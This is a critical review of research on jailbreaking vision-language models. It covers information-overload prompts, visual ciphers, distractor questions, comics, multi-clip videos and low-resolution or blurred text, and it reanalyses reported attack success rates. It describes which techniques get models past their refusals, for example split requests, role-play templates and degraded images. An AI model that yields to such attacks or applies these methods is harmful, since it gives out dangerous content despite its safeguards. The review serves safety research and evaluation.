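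These small drops may understate the layout's effect. If the reduced versions still included the plain INFER prompt, as seems likely, the layout could matter only for requests where INFER had failed. On InternVL2, INFER failed on 19.0% of requests. The second prompt succeeded on a further 9.7% of all requests with the layout and 4.6% without it, so the layout roughly doubled what the second prompt added. On InternVL3.5, INFER failed on 36.6% of requests, and the second prompt succeeded on a further 20.5% of all requests with the layout and 19.1% without it.

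Removing one part at a time can also hide overlap. If the rules and the layout each bypass the same refusals, removing either one will appear to have little effect, even though removing both might have a much larger one. The ablation doesn't include a version with both removed or one with only the dense prompt.

Tuning matters mainly for Qwen3-VL, the newest Qwen model tested. Ten versions of INFER+ with randomly chosen settings had an average success rate of 62.7% on Qwen3-VL, compared with 74.5% after tuning. On the other four models, the average with random settings was within 3.4 points of the tuned rate.

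### Transfer between models

Zhang and colleagues tuned INFER+ on each open model they attacked. For the three commercial models, they tuned it on Qwen2-VL as a surrogate.

They also tested whether prompts tuned on one open model work on others. The abstract gives an average success rate of 84.6% "in transfer attacks" for prompts tuned on Qwen2-VL, but this includes the attack on Qwen2-VL itself. Without it, the average is 84.2%. Tuning on the attacked model gives 84.5% on the same dataset, so prompts tuned on Qwen2-VL work almost as well on other models. The paper also mistakenly gives 87.9% for prompts tuned on Qwen2-VL and tested on Llama 3.2-Vision, while its detailed results show 88.1% for that pair and 87.9% for the reverse.

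Averaged over all 20 pairs of different models, prompts tuned on one model and transferred to another succeeded 81.0% of the time, compared with 80.0% for untuned prompts with random settings. In 9 of the 20 pairs, the transferred prompts did worse than the random average for the attacked model. For example, prompts tuned on Llama 3.2-Vision succeeded 58.3% of the time on Qwen3-VL, 4.4 percentage points below random settings.

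INFER+, unlike altered pixels, transfers to other models mostly because its basic design works on all five open models under almost any settings. This arguably makes it more worrying, since an attacker who skipped the tuning would lose little.

Qwen2-VL is the only surrogate whose settings beat the random average on every other model, and they worked better on Qwen3-VL (75.5%) than Qwen3-VL's own settings did. The results for commercial models rely on this surrogate alone, so another choice might have produced lower success rates. The requests used for tuning and testing came from the same two datasets, but the search probably couldn't adapt very closely to particular requests because it only chooses among a limited set of rules and layouts.

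### What changed besides complexity

The largest single improvement in the paper comes from INFER, before any dense layout is added. On Qwen3-VL, the datasets' own typographic images succeeded on 4.4% of MM-SafetyBench requests, while INFER succeeded on 44.2%. On HADES, the rate rose from 2.5% to 70.0%. Both attacks use the same requests and the same generated pictures, and both divide each request into a harmful phrase and a harmless-looking instruction. If the extra cross-modal processing explains the difference, its effect is large.

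But INFER also changes several other things. It moves the instruction from the typed text into the image, where safety training may be weaker. It puts more writing in the picture. Its new typed text refers to that writing and instructs the model to respond to it, and Zhang and colleagues describe this text as "a refined jailbreak text template". Templates of this kind were developed against text-only models, where there is no image to overload. The framing of the request may therefore contribute more to the attack's success than the chain of references does.

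The paper does not include a version that keeps the typed text but shortens the chain, or one that keeps the chain but uses neutral wording. Some outside evidence suggests that the wording may affect the results. *MMJailBench* (2026), a benchmark designed to separate factors that other tests mix together, found that prompt framing was the main source of variation in jailbreak outcomes.

In *Reference Attack*, Wang, Fu and Gao (2026) come closest to testing the chain itself. Their attack also makes a model follow references from typed text into other material. They varied the number of references on GPT-4o, using 500 requests. The success rate was 18.6% when the request was typed plainly with no references, 32.6% with one reference, 75.2% with two and 97.6% with three.

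Processing load may not fully explain the increase in success rates, because the wording of the prompts, including their instructions about how to answer, changed along with the length of the chain. The first step also moved the request from typed text into an image. The researchers sent each prompt three times and counted a success if any answer violated the provider's policies, which helps to explain rates near 100%.

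They explain the rise partly by concealment, since a longer chain hides the request better from safety checks. Their mathematical model covers something else, namely the chance that the model follows the chain to its end. In simplified form it is

$$P(n) = (S a)^{n/L}$$

where $n$ is the number of references, $S$ is the number of attention heads in a layer, $a$ is the attention weight between two related tokens, and $L$ is the number of layers. In a long input the attention is spread thinly, so $Sa$ is below 1 and $P(n)$ falls as the chain gets longer. Wang, Fu and Gao say that the measured rise confirms their theory, but this formula predicts a fall. Whatever made longer chains more successful is missing from it. It could be concealment, overload or the changed wording.

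Their other tests show that the image isn't essential. A chain of two references succeeded 59.4% of the time when everything was typed, compared with 75.2% when part of it was in an image, though the wording differed here too. When they replaced the image with a data file, whose text the model can read directly, the success rate on two newer models went from 95.2% to 96.6% (OpenAI's GPT-5.2) and from 97.6% to 98.2% (Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash).

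The averages include requests for legal, financial and health advice, on which the attack always succeeded and where a violation is often less serious. Excluding these requests lowers the success rate with images on GPT-5.2 only to 93.1%. If a plain data file works as well as a picture, the difficulty of reading text from pixels can't explain the attack's success, but the work of following the references still could.

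### Independent checks and newer models

Promptfoo's *Information-Overloading Jailbreaks in Vision-Language Models*, an entry in the software vendor's catalogue of attacks, states that "independent reproduction is not documented" for INFER and INFER+. Wang, Fu and Gao tested a related attack with different prompts, so their tests don't count as a replication.

Yan, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Red-teaming the Multimodal Reasoning*, have at least measured CS-DJ, the strongest baseline, on two of the same commercial models. They report success rates of 26% on GPT-4.1 mini and 71% on Gemini 2.5 Flash. Zhang and colleagues found the opposite order, with GPT-4.1 mini more vulnerable (56.4% and 65.0%) than Gemini (54.7% and 50.9%).

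Yan and colleagues used a different set of requests, allowed five attempts per request and judged responses with StrongREJECT, any of which could change the success rates. Allowing five attempts should raise the rates, so the low figure for GPT-4.1 mini must have some other cause. The baseline's success rate varies so much that INFER+'s 27.5-point lead on commercial models may not hold under other test conditions.

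The original test included newer versions of two of its five open models. From Qwen2-VL to Qwen3-VL, the attack success rate on MM-SafetyBench fell from 51.7% to 4.4% for the datasets' own images, from 79.0% to 44.2% for INFER, and from 86.2% to 74.5% for INFER+. From InternVL2 to InternVL3.5, the rate for INFER+ fell from 90.7% to 83.9%. The newer versions resist all three attacks better, but the success rate of INFER+ fell the least. Yan's group used Llama 4 Maverick, the successor to Llama 3.2-Vision, in their tests.

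The three commercial models attacked in the paper were all small, inexpensive versions, and newer models now exist. Gemini 3.5 Flash came out on 19 May 2026, before the paper, according to Google Cloud's list of current models. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite*, a model card with results from July 2026, compares that model with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini. All three are newer than the models attacked in the paper.

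Exact replication is getting harder too. From 1 December 2026, Google redirects requests made through its developer interface for Gemini 2.5 Flash to Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, according to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*. A researcher who repeated the test through that interface under the old name would be testing a different model. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite remains available.

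## Tests that spread a request over several images, video frames or a code

Other researchers have varied a model's workload more directly than the INFER+ tests did, by putting a request into code, splitting it over several images or spreading it across the frames of a video. If the overload hypothesis is right, extra material should weaken refusals even when it adds nothing to the request.

### The same code in pictures and in type

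*Jailbreaking Vision-Language Models Through the Visual Modality* (Azulay, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) replaces the words of harmful requests with symbols and supplies a key for decoding them. The key and the coded sentence are images in the visual version and typed in the text version, which uses nonsense words instead of symbols. The abstract reports that the visual cipher succeeded 40.9% of the time on Claude Haiku 4.5, compared with 10.7% for the text cipher. This was by far the largest gap among the six models.

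The table gives success rates in percent for a single attempt and for the best of five attempts. The cipher rates are consistent with a set of 159 requests.

| Model | Text, one attempt | Visual, one attempt | Text, five attempts | Visual, five attempts | FigStep, five attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4.4 | 15.1 | 10.7 | 40.9 | 45.9 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 74.8 | 90.6 | 89.3 | 97.5 | 10.1 |
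| GPT-5.2 | 1.9 | 3.8 | 5.7 | 8.2 | 3.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 70.4 | 62.9 | 86.8 | 86.2 | 49.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 58.5 | 62.3 | 84.9 | 87.4 | 11.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7.5 | 8.2 | 15.1 | 14.5 | 10.1 |

With a single attempt, the gap on Claude is 10.7 percentage points instead of 30.2. On four of the other five models, the five-attempt rates differ by 2.5 points or less, and on two of those four the text cipher leads by the equivalent of one request. Averaged over the five models, the visual cipher succeeds 58.8% of the time and the text cipher 56.4%.

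Both versions use the same request, word-by-word encoding and instruction to decode before answering, so the test compares pictures with typed text. It can't show the effect of decoding itself, because both versions require it. Claude's weakness could come from having to recognise symbols, from the unfamiliar format, or from safety training that covers typed codes better than pictured ones. Researchers had published a jailbreak using typed ciphers by 2024, so developers may well have trained their models against them.

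Decoding probably doesn't explain Claude's results, because FigStep, whose words are plainly legible, succeeded slightly more often than the visual cipher with five attempts and much more often with one (33.0% against 15.1%). Gemini 3 Flash resisted FigStep but answered both ciphers nearly every time, so for that model the code seems to matter far more than the picture. It is unclear whether the code works because it takes effort to decode or because it is unfamiliar.

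Azulay and colleagues also tested visual and text versions of three other attacks, which replace something in a picture or hint at a word with riddles. Across all four attacks, the visual version did better in only 11 of 23 comparisons. The text riddles beat the visual ones on all five models that had results for both, by 39.6% to 13.8% on Claude. The researchers think the pictures were too ambiguous, and models did misunderstand the visual riddles more often.

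An attack can therefore fail because it is too hard for the model. In *Breaking Multimodal LLM Safety via Video-Driven Prompting*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) tested an older attack that turns the request into a video puzzle. The attack succeeded 0.3% of the time on VideoLLaMA2-7B and 2.1% on Qwen2-VL-7B, but 21.7% on the newer Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The researchers attribute the low rates to the models' limited ability to solve puzzles.

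### Splitting a request and padding it

Text-DJ splits a harmful request into milder questions and shows them as images of text among unrelated, harmless questions. In *Text is All You Need for Vision-Language Model Jailbreaking*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026) compared it with CS-DJ, which uses pictures as distractors, and concluded that "semantic distraction" works better than "visual distraction". Across six models, Text-DJ succeeded on an average of 54.3% of the 750 HADES requests, compared with 45.4% for CS-DJ. On 300 requests from another collection, HEx-PHI, the averages were 49.8% and 39.6%. Text-DJ's lead on HADES ranged from 1.3 percentage points on Qwen3-VL-30B to 14.1 on Qwen3-VL-8B. On HEx-PHI, it led by only one request on Gemini 2.5 Flash.

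The two methods also differ in their typed instructions and in how they split the request, so this comparison doesn't show that unrelated questions distract a model more than unrelated pictures. Testing that would require surrounding the same split request with each in turn. The researchers' tests of Text-DJ's individual parts are more informative. The table gives success rates in percent on HADES for three sizes of Qwen3-VL.

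| Version of Text-DJ | 4B | 8B | 30B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard (nine distractors) | 48.1 | 52.7 | 57.6 |
| No distractors | 30.5 | 27.2 | 56.5 |
| Fifteen distractors | 45.1 | 46.8 | 57.7 |
| Request not split | 12.1 | 9.1 | 22.1 |
| Everything typed | 20.1 | 11.6 | 20.3 |

Without distractors, the attack worked on 27% to 57% of requests, though the paper calls it "ineffective". Adding nine distractors raised the rate by 17.6 points on the smallest model and 25.5 on the middle one, and adding more didn't raise it further. The distractors are questions unrelated to the request, so this is some of the better evidence that extra material can weaken refusals by itself. It isn't conclusive, because a page of mostly harmless questions may also look more innocent.

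The largest model was the most vulnerable when there were no distractors, and its rate stayed between 53.9% and 57.7% however many there were. A more capable model might have capacity to spare, which would explain the steady rate, but then it should also have been the safest model without distractors.

Splitting the request raised success rates by 35 to 44 points on all three models. A split request takes more work to put together, and it also lacks the most plainly harmful wording. Either could explain the rise. When the request was left whole, success rates stayed low even with nine distractors, so a crowded image evidently doesn't stop these models from refusing most openly harmful requests.

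The typed version contains as many questions and needs the same connections between them, yet it succeeded far less often. The different order of the questions doesn't explain the gap, because the pictured attack still reached 39.9%, 50.8% and 56.0% with the parts of the request at the end, as in the typed version. The remaining possible causes are weaker safety training on pictured text and the effort of reading it. Lowering the resolution or using a different font changed the success rates by at most 3.6 points, nearly always downwards, so these tests give no sign that harder reading helps the attack.

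A comic also divides a request into parts, but it adds information. In *Sequential Comics for Jailbreaking Multimodal Large Language Models via Structured Visual Storytelling*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025) had a language model turn each request into a story and an image generator draw it in panels. They tested eleven models on 1,556 requests from MM-SafetyBench and HADES, and counted a success if a GPT-4 judge gave any of up to five attempts the top score. Success rates averaged 83.4% on MM-SafetyBench and 83.7% on HADES. The paper's table gives 90.97% for MM-SafetyBench, but the eleven results average 83.4%. GPT-5 had the lowest rates, at 47.3% and 22.5%, while rates for several open models exceeded 95% on both sets.

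The researchers then kept the typed instruction simple and unchanged while varying the visual format. Attacks succeeded 13.1% of the time with a picture generated directly from the request, 58.6% with a comic whose panels were joined into one image, and 59.8% with the panels as separate images. The 1.2-point gain from separating the panels is weak evidence that doing so helps, because the researchers report 62.9% elsewhere in the paper for what appears to be the same separate-panel set-up.

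Zhang, Yang and colleagues attribute the rise from 13.1% to 58.6% to the models' tendency to follow a story. But the comics also showed steps and materials that the language model had already generated, while the single picture may not have conveyed the request at all, since the researchers say image generators often turn harmful prompts into harmless pictures. They didn't vary the number of panels, shuffle them, or show the same steps without a story. More elaborate typed instructions, including role-play, raised the rate for separate panels to 78.7%, so wording also accounts for a good part of the final result.

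### Longer videos with nothing new in them

It is easy to add clips to a video without changing the request. In *Jailbreaking Multimodal Large Language Models using Multi-Clip Video*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2026) made videos for 1,460 requests by joining two-second clips, each showing a different scene related to the request. The request was either typed or written in the video. GPT-4o mini scored the answers from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted as a successful jailbreak.

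In a preliminary test on four Qwen models, the researchers doubled the frame rate, so the models received twice as many frames of the same scenes. With four clips and a typed request, the success rate fell by less than one point on every model. In another test, on four models from three families, they repeated a single clip. Going from two repetitions to four changed the success rate by at most 1.4 points.

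Wang, He and colleagues turned still images into videos by repeating each one for four frames. They used six kinds of image, including FigStep's, and tested three open models on 2,000 requests and two commercial ones on 160. The average success rate overall was 13.6% for single images and 13.7% for videos. Using video raised the rate for three kinds of image and lowered it for the other three. For FigStep images, it raised the rate on all five models, by 0.7 to 5.6 percentage points. But the abstract's claim that simply repeating a harmful image can bypass safety training doesn't hold for harmful images in general.

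These results are evidence against length alone being the cause. They are weaker evidence about decoding effort, because a model may need little extra effort to interpret a frame it has already seen.

### Different scenes and different wordings

When Kang's group added different clips instead, success rates were higher with four clips than with one on all eight open models, whether the request was typed or written in the video. With typed requests, the average rise was 7.9 points, ranging from 0.3 on LLaVA-Video-7B to 18.0 on Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The average rate across models for requests about illegal activity rose from 43.2% to 63.2%. With the request written in the video, the average rise was 3.1 points, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B was the only model whose rate rose by more than four points.

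A fifth clip added little to the rate on the four open models tested with five clips. Among the commercial models, when the request was in the video, using five clips instead of one raised the rate on Gemini 2.5 Flash from 34.3% to 41.3% but lowered it on GPT-5 mini from 26.2% to 23.3%.

The table compares the multi-clip videos with several controls, with rates in percent. In every case, the request is written in the images or video.

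| Model | One clip | Four different clips | One clip shown four times | Text-only video | Frames as separate images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 69.0 | 80.3 | 63.8 | 67.5 | 50.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 72.4 | 73.2 | 54.7 | 72.7 | 58.0 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 64.0 | 65.3 | 45.3 | 64.9 | 46.7 |
| LLaVA-Video-7B | 49.9 | 50.7 | 28.4 | 39.5 | 32.8 |

Kang and colleagues attribute the models' vulnerability to varied content because four different clips give a rate 16 to 22 points higher than one repeated clip. But repeating a clip also gives a rate up to 21.5 points lower than showing it once. They don't explain why, and the repeated-clip test may have differed in some other way. Four different clips add only 0.8 to 11.2 points compared with a single clip, which is probably a fairer estimate of the effect of variety.

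Even this smaller effect may not come from variety alone. Each new clip shows something else about the harmful request, so the model receives content that is both more varied and more relevant. Adding clips of unrelated scenes would have separated the two effects. Text-DJ's harmless questions are the closest to such a control, and they made a difference on only two of three models.

Wang, He and colleagues kept the number of frames at four and varied the wording of the request from frame to frame. The supplement to *Breaking Multimodal LLM Safety via Video-Driven Prompting* (2026) reports that attacks on Qwen2.5-VL succeeded 25.0% of the time with identical FigStep frames and 35.6% of the time with randomly chosen wordings. These percentages are consistent with a sample of 160 requests, in which case the difference would be 17 requests.

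They attribute the difference to change over time in the video. But a video with several wordings is more likely to include one that the model doesn't recognise as harmful. The attack also uses its own typed prompt, which asks the model to merge the frames' meanings. A better test of their explanation would keep the words and the typed prompt the same and change only how the frames look.

### Images and video with the same content

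Video may also be a weak point because developers have done less safety training on it. When Kang's group supplied the frames of the four-clip videos as separate images, success rates fell by 15 to 30 points. The scenes and words were the same, so the amount of content can't explain the difference. The rates also didn't rise when the number of images went from 8 to 32. Weaker safety training on video would explain both results, although the models may also process the frames of a video differently from separate images.

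The text-only video, which shows the written request without any scenes, did almost as well as four clips on Qwen3-VL-8B and InternVL3.5-8B. Hiding the wording in a video was enough for these two models, since the changing scenes added less than half a point. The scenes added 12.7 points on Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 11.2 points on LLaVA-Video-7B.

The size of the video effect is uncertain. On Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the success rate in Kang's study was 50.5% for images and 80.3% for video. Wang, He and colleagues found a much smaller difference on the same model, with 25.7% for a single FigStep image and 29.4% for the same image repeated as a video. The second comparison is cleaner because only the repetition and format change, but a video of identical frames is unlike most real videos. In a smaller test, a system prompt that told the model to check text in images and video cut the rate for repeated FigStep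 frames from 25.0% to zero, which is easier to explain if the model could already read the requests.

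## Experiments on text that is hard to read

Blurring text makes it harder to read without changing the request or adding distractors, extra scenes or chains of references, so varying legibility is a fairly direct test of the overload hypothesis. *Hard to Read, Easy to Jailbreak* (Song, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports that attacks on several models worked best when the text was degraded but still mostly readable. A team at Cisco varied the size and condition of the text and found no clear peak in attack success at intermediate legibility.

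### Why developers shrink text into images

Because an image's token count depends on its size, a page of small print can take fewer tokens than the same words typed. *DeepSeek-OCR* (2025) describes a model that can recover more than ten text tokens from each image token. *Glyph* (2026) reports a three- to fourfold reduction in tokens with little loss of accuracy. With stronger compression, a model limited to 128,000 tokens could handle tasks that would otherwise need up to a million.

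Some programmers already convert text to images to save money. The Decoder's *Open-source tool pxpipe hides text in PNGs to cut Claude Code* describes pxpipe, which turns the bulky parts of a coding agent's input into images. In one example, 48,000 characters of instructions and documentation take about 25,000 tokens as text and 2,700 as an image. The developer puts the average saving at 59 to 70%. However, the model can make mistakes when it has to reproduce a string exactly.

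Lowering the resolution saves more tokens but makes the letters harder to read, and *Glyph* became more accurate when its developers raised the resolution. *A Picture is Worth a Thousand Tokens* tests five commercially available models. Only the Claude and Qwen models benefited from the method, and they gave exactly the right answer in 43 to 77% of cases. Another compression system, *FocusVTC* (2026), defaults to a resolution within the range that Song's group tested, so a developer who only wants a cheaper service could recreate part of their experiment by accident.

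### Attack success at nine resolutions

Song and colleagues collected 770 harmful requests from three public benchmarks and put each into a role-play scenario. They rendered each scenario as an image at nine resolutions, from illegible to sharp, which produced 6,930 images. To measure how well each model could read the images, they asked it to transcribe them. They separately asked it to answer the question in each image.

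Three judge models labelled each answer as harmful or not. They gave the same label to 95.9% of the answers, and human experts decided the rest. An answer that showed willingness to comply with an obviously harmful request was also labelled harmful, even if it contained no usable instructions.

At the lowest resolution, the models could transcribe almost nothing, and every success rate was below 1%. The rates rose as the text became readable, peaked, and then fell as the text became sharp, a pattern Song and colleagues call an inverted U. The table gives success rates in percent and the share of characters each model transcribed correctly at its peak success rate.

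| Model | Typed text | Sharpest image | Peak | Characters read at the peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 12.7 | 2.1 | 32.5 | 84.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 42.9 | 92.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8.0 | 0.0 | 40.8 | 94.5 |
| Doubao Seed 1.6 | 17.3 | 4.7 | 47.1 | 77.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-Plus | 35.3 | 44.5 | 70.3 | 91.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 31.4 | 35.1 | 67.4 | 92.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 36.7 | 46.4 | 86.2 | 96.0 |
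| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 47.5 | 48.1 | 57.5 | 99.5 |
| GLM-4.5V | 29.2 | 58.3 | 66.7 | 97.2 |
| Intern-S1 | 90.8 | 90.0 | 95.0 | 99.7 |

These figures come from the paper's detailed results, which don't always match its summary. For Qwen3-VL-235B, the summary pairs the peak attack success rate with a reading accuracy of 96.5%, but the model reached that accuracy only at a higher resolution, where the attack succeeded slightly less often.

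GPT-4.1, the two Claude models and ByteDance's Doubao fit the inverted U best. They gave harmful answers to almost none of the sharp images, but to between 32% and 47% of the images at their peaks. The Qwen models also have clear peaks, but they gave harmful answers to more than a third of the sharp images.

For the last three models in the table, the curve mostly rises, then dips slightly, by 9.4 percentage points for Gemini, 8.4 for GLM-4.5V and 5.0 for Intern-S1. GLM-4.5V and Intern-S1 may have been tested on fewer requests than the others. Allowing for rounding, 18 of the 20 success rates published for these two models match a whole number of requests out of 120, while several don't match any whole number out of 770. If the real number was 120, the dips amount to ten requests for GLM-4.5V and six for Intern-S1, which could easily be chance.

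Two quantities determine the shape of such a curve. If $U$ is the share of requests that the model understands, and $H$ is the share of those that it answers harmfully, then

$$\text{ASR} = U \times H$$

Clearer text raises $U$. If $H$ stayed the same, the success rate would rise with legibility and level off. It can fall at high resolution only if $H$ falls, meaning the model refuses more of what it understands. Since $U$ can't exceed 1, $H$ for Claude Sonnet 4.5 must have been at least 42.9% at the peak, and $H$ was about zero for sharp text. So degraded text weakened this model's refusals.

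Song and colleagues attribute this to "Cognitive Overload". They also cite layer-by-layer safety probes, a plot of the model's internal vectors and a defence that makes the model transcribe the text first. But the text's unfamiliarity could produce the same curve. Illegible text would have no effect, and the model would have learned to refuse sharp text. Text between these extremes could get past its refusals because the model can read it but it looks unlike anything in the model's safety training.

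### Padding, templates and other kinds of damage

Sharp images contain more pixels, so they take up more tokens, about eight times as many for Qwen3-VL-235B. To test whether the extra tokens protect the model, Song's group padded the low-resolution images with blank space until the token counts were equal. The attack on Qwen3-VL-235B still succeeded 69.4% of the time, compared with 67.4% without padding and 35.1% for sharp images. On Doubao, padding lowered the rate only from 47.1% to 42.1%.

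Padding rules out the total number of tokens as the cause, but not the number of tokens that cover the text. The text in a padded image still covers the same few tokens, and each represents far more writing than a token in a sharp image does. The paper therefore goes too far in claiming that the test "conclusively proves" that decoding is the problem.

Blurring controls better for token count, because a blurred full-size image spreads the words over as many tokens as a sharp one. Blur raised the success rate from 3.5% to 46.9% on Doubao and from 8.1% to 64.9% on Qwen3-VL. The other kinds of damage (distortion, interfering lines, mosaic, noise and occlusion) raised it by only 6.0 to 10.3 points on Doubao and 3.7 to 9.7 points on Qwen3-VL.

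If the overload hypothesis is right, images that are equally hard to read should have similar effects. The paper doesn't give reading accuracy for each kind of damage, so the blurred images may simply have come closest to the difficulty at which attacks work best. Song's group also tested eight levels of blur but only five levels of each of the other kinds of damage.

A more serious problem is that the baseline success rate, measured with sharp images, differs between tests on Qwen3-VL. It was 8.1% in the damage test and 35.1% in the padding test. In the template test, it was 35.1% with the role-play scenario and 3.1% without it. Blur has a large effect with any of these baselines. But if 35.1% is the right comparison for the damaged images, every other kind of damage made the attack on Qwen3-VL *less* successful, and the claim that all kinds of visual damage weaken refusals doesn't hold.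 The choice of baseline matters little on Doubao, where the rates are all between 3.5% and 5.2%.

The role-play scenario also accounts for much of the attack's success. The table gives success rates in percent with and without it.

| Input | Doubao, without | Doubao, with | Qwen3-VL, without | Qwen3-VL, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typed text | 0.0 | 17.3 | 0.0 | 31.4 |
| Sharp image | 3.5 | 5.2 | 3.1 | 35.1 |
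| Low-resolution image | 9.2 | 47.1 | 11.7 | 67.4 |

Lowering the resolution of a plainly worded request added only 5.7 points on Doubao and 8.6 on Qwen3-VL, compared with 41.9 and 32.3 when the request used the role-play scenario. Song and colleagues conclude that the weakness exists without the scenario, which seems right, but the weakness is small in that case.

The scenario comes from a published jailbreak, so developers may have trained their models to recognise it. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, refused it every time it was typed or sharply rendered. Low resolution may therefore work partly by making a familiar jailbreak harder to recognise. Low resolution also raised success with Chinese requests, by 21.0 points on GPT-4.1, 26.7 on Qwen3-VL and 53.6 on Doubao, which makes it less likely that the effect depends on English wording.

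### How readable was the text?

Song's argument depends on the models being able to read the text in the range where attacks work best. To check this independently, the researchers ran PaddleOCR, a text-recognition program, on the images from this range. It recognised 67.7% of the characters and 65.9% of the words. This shows, as they say, that the text wasn't completely destroyed, but a page with a third of its words missing is not easy to read.

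Most of the models transcribed the text much more accurately than that. They may recognize characters better than PaddleOCR, but they may also be inferring words from context. In *Visual Merit or Linguistic Crutch?*, Liang, Ying and colleagues (2026) altered texts so that the surrounding words no longer helped, and DeepSeek-OCR's accuracy dropped from about 90% to 20%. Song's images contained fluent English in a recurring scenario, which makes words easier to infer.

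An average over all characters also doesn't show which words the model misread. When the success rate against Claude Sonnet 4.5 peaked, the model was transcribing 92.0% of characters correctly. The rate had fallen to 0.1% when transcription accuracy reached 99.3%. Perhaps the errors at the peak affected the words that made a request recognisably harmful, while the model could read enough of the rest to give an answer that the judges counted as a success. Measuring accuracy on those words alone could have tested this.

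Misreading is a weaker explanation for Qwen3-VL-32B. The model transcribed 98.8% of characters correctly at a resolution where attacks succeeded 80.9% of the time. At the sharpest resolution, it transcribed 99.8% correctly and the attack success rate fell to 46.4%. This small gain in reading accuracy is unlikely to explain a drop of more than 34 points, unless the model reads less accurately when answering a request than when transcribing one. The result is probably Song's best evidence that refusals can weaken while the text remains readable. By contrast, Chen, Xu and colleagues found that lowering the resolution of Text-DJ's images made the attack little or no more effective.

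### Cisco's test of font size

Balakrishnan, Mendapara and Garg (2026), in *Reading Between the Pixels*, rendered 1,000 harmful prompts at twelve font sizes on a fixed-size canvas and tested them on four models. Most of the prompts already contained a jailbreak. The researchers accessed the three commercial models with the provider's guardrails switched off. A GPT-4o judge counted a response as a success if it contained any information that could help someone with harmful intent. The table gives success rates in percent.

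| Model | Smallest font | Largest font | Highest rate at any size | Typed text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.3 | 5.7 | 7.7 | 35.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.2 | 18.0 | 21.6 | 46.6 |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 15.0 | 74.5 | 75.5 | 85.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 23.9 | 46.0 | 48.2 | 48.9 |

Overall, success rose quickly with legibility over the smallest font sizes and then levelled off. The researchers write in the abstract that mid-range fonts achieve "peak effectiveness", but these peaks are only 1.0 to 3.6 points above the rates for the largest font. When they tested one medium size twice, the rate on Qwen3-VL-4B was 48.2% the first time and 43.4% the second, so rates could vary between runs by more than the height of these peaks. Claude's highest rate came at one of the smaller sizes, which might be a weaker version of Song's peak.

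Claude Sonnet 4.5 is in both studies, so the type of model can't explain the disagreement. In Song's test, its rate rose from zero to 42.9% and fell back to zero as the text became sharper, whereas in Cisco's it rose and never fell back. Cisco's font sizes were at least as closely spaced as Song's resolutions, and Song's rates for Claude stayed above 30% at three neighbouring resolutions, so Cisco probably didn't skip over a similar peak.

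The image format doesn't seem to be the reason either. Song's padded images showed small text on a large blank background, much like Cisco's smallest fonts, and they still had high success rates on the two models tested. The prompts are a more likely reason. Claude always refused Song's role-play scenario when the text was clearly legible, so its refusal rate could drop a lot. It gave harmful answers to almost half of Cisco's prompts when they were typed, so poor legibility had less room to increase its harmful answers.

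### Blur, rotation and embedding distance

The two studies' results also differ on blur. Cisco applied nine visual changes to medium-sized text. Heavy blur reduced the success rate from 6.0% to 2.7% on GPT-4o, from 18.0% to 0.7% on Claude, from 74.5% to 26.7% on Mistral and from 43.4% to 25.2% on Qwen3-VL-4B. Moderate blur lowered it on every model too, but only by 0.5 to 5.1 percentage points.

Song's group tested more blur strengths, so they were more likely to find one that weakened refusals while leaving the text readable. The strengths aren't directly comparable between the studies, because the same blur damages smaller letters more. Cisco's results do show that blur doesn't generally help an attack.

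Rotating the text by 30 degrees cut the success rate on Mistral to 37.7%, about half the original rate, while GPT-4o's hardly changed. Claude's rate fell from 18.0% to 8.3%, although the paper also describes Claude as relatively stable under rotation.

Balakrishnan and colleagues then looked for a single measure that could predict these differences. An embedding model turns text and images into vectors, so that similar content should get similar vectors. If $u$ is the vector for an image of a prompt and $v$ is the vector for the same prompt as text, their distance is

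$$d = \left\lVert \frac{u}{\lVert u \rVert} - \frac{v}{\lVert v \rVert} \right\rVert_2 = \sqrt{2 - 2\cos\theta}$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the vectors. The distance is 0 when they point the same way and 2 when they point in opposite directions. With one of the two embedding models, the average distance fell from 1.265 for the smallest font to 1.090 for the largest. In terms of cosine similarity, that is a rise from about 0.20 to 0.41.

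Across font sizes, greater distance was associated with lower success rates on every model, with correlations between −0.71 and −0.93. The correlations were calculated from twelve pairs of averages, not from 1,000 individual prompts, and the smallest fonts strongly influenced them. As font size increased, the distance kept shrinking after the success rates had levelled off.

Other comparisons in the paper show that embedding distance doesn't predict whether a model will refuse what it reads, though it may be a reasonable gauge of how legible an image is. Images with added noise were slightly closer to the text than unaltered images, yet GPT-4o and Claude gave harmful answers to them a little less often. Prompts from GPTFuzz, an automated jailbreak method, had the smallest average distance of the four kinds of prompt but never succeeded as images on GPT-4o.

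### Unreadable, refused or ignored

In a follow-up, *One Perturbation, Two Failure Modes*, Balakrishnan and Mendapara (2026) sorted failed attacks by cause. They chose 50 prompts that had worked as typed text on GPT-4o and Claude but failed as degraded images. When the text was very small, GPT-4o couldn't read 35 of the 50 images and refused 10. The researchers then altered the images to bring their embeddings closer to those of the text. GPT-4o now failed to read only 10, but making the text readable mostly led to more refusals, which rose to 28, and just one attack succeeded.

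Mistral refused less, and its success rate on the same small text rose from 44% to 58%. Claude's success rate on heavily blurred images rose from 0% to 28%, mainly because it stopped returning empty answers. On rotated text, Claude's refusals fell from 27 to 19, so better legibility isn't the whole explanation. Some of these gains may be due to chance, because the researchers had selected prompts that failed on GPT-4o and Claude the first time, so those models' success rates started at zero and could not fall on a second attempt.

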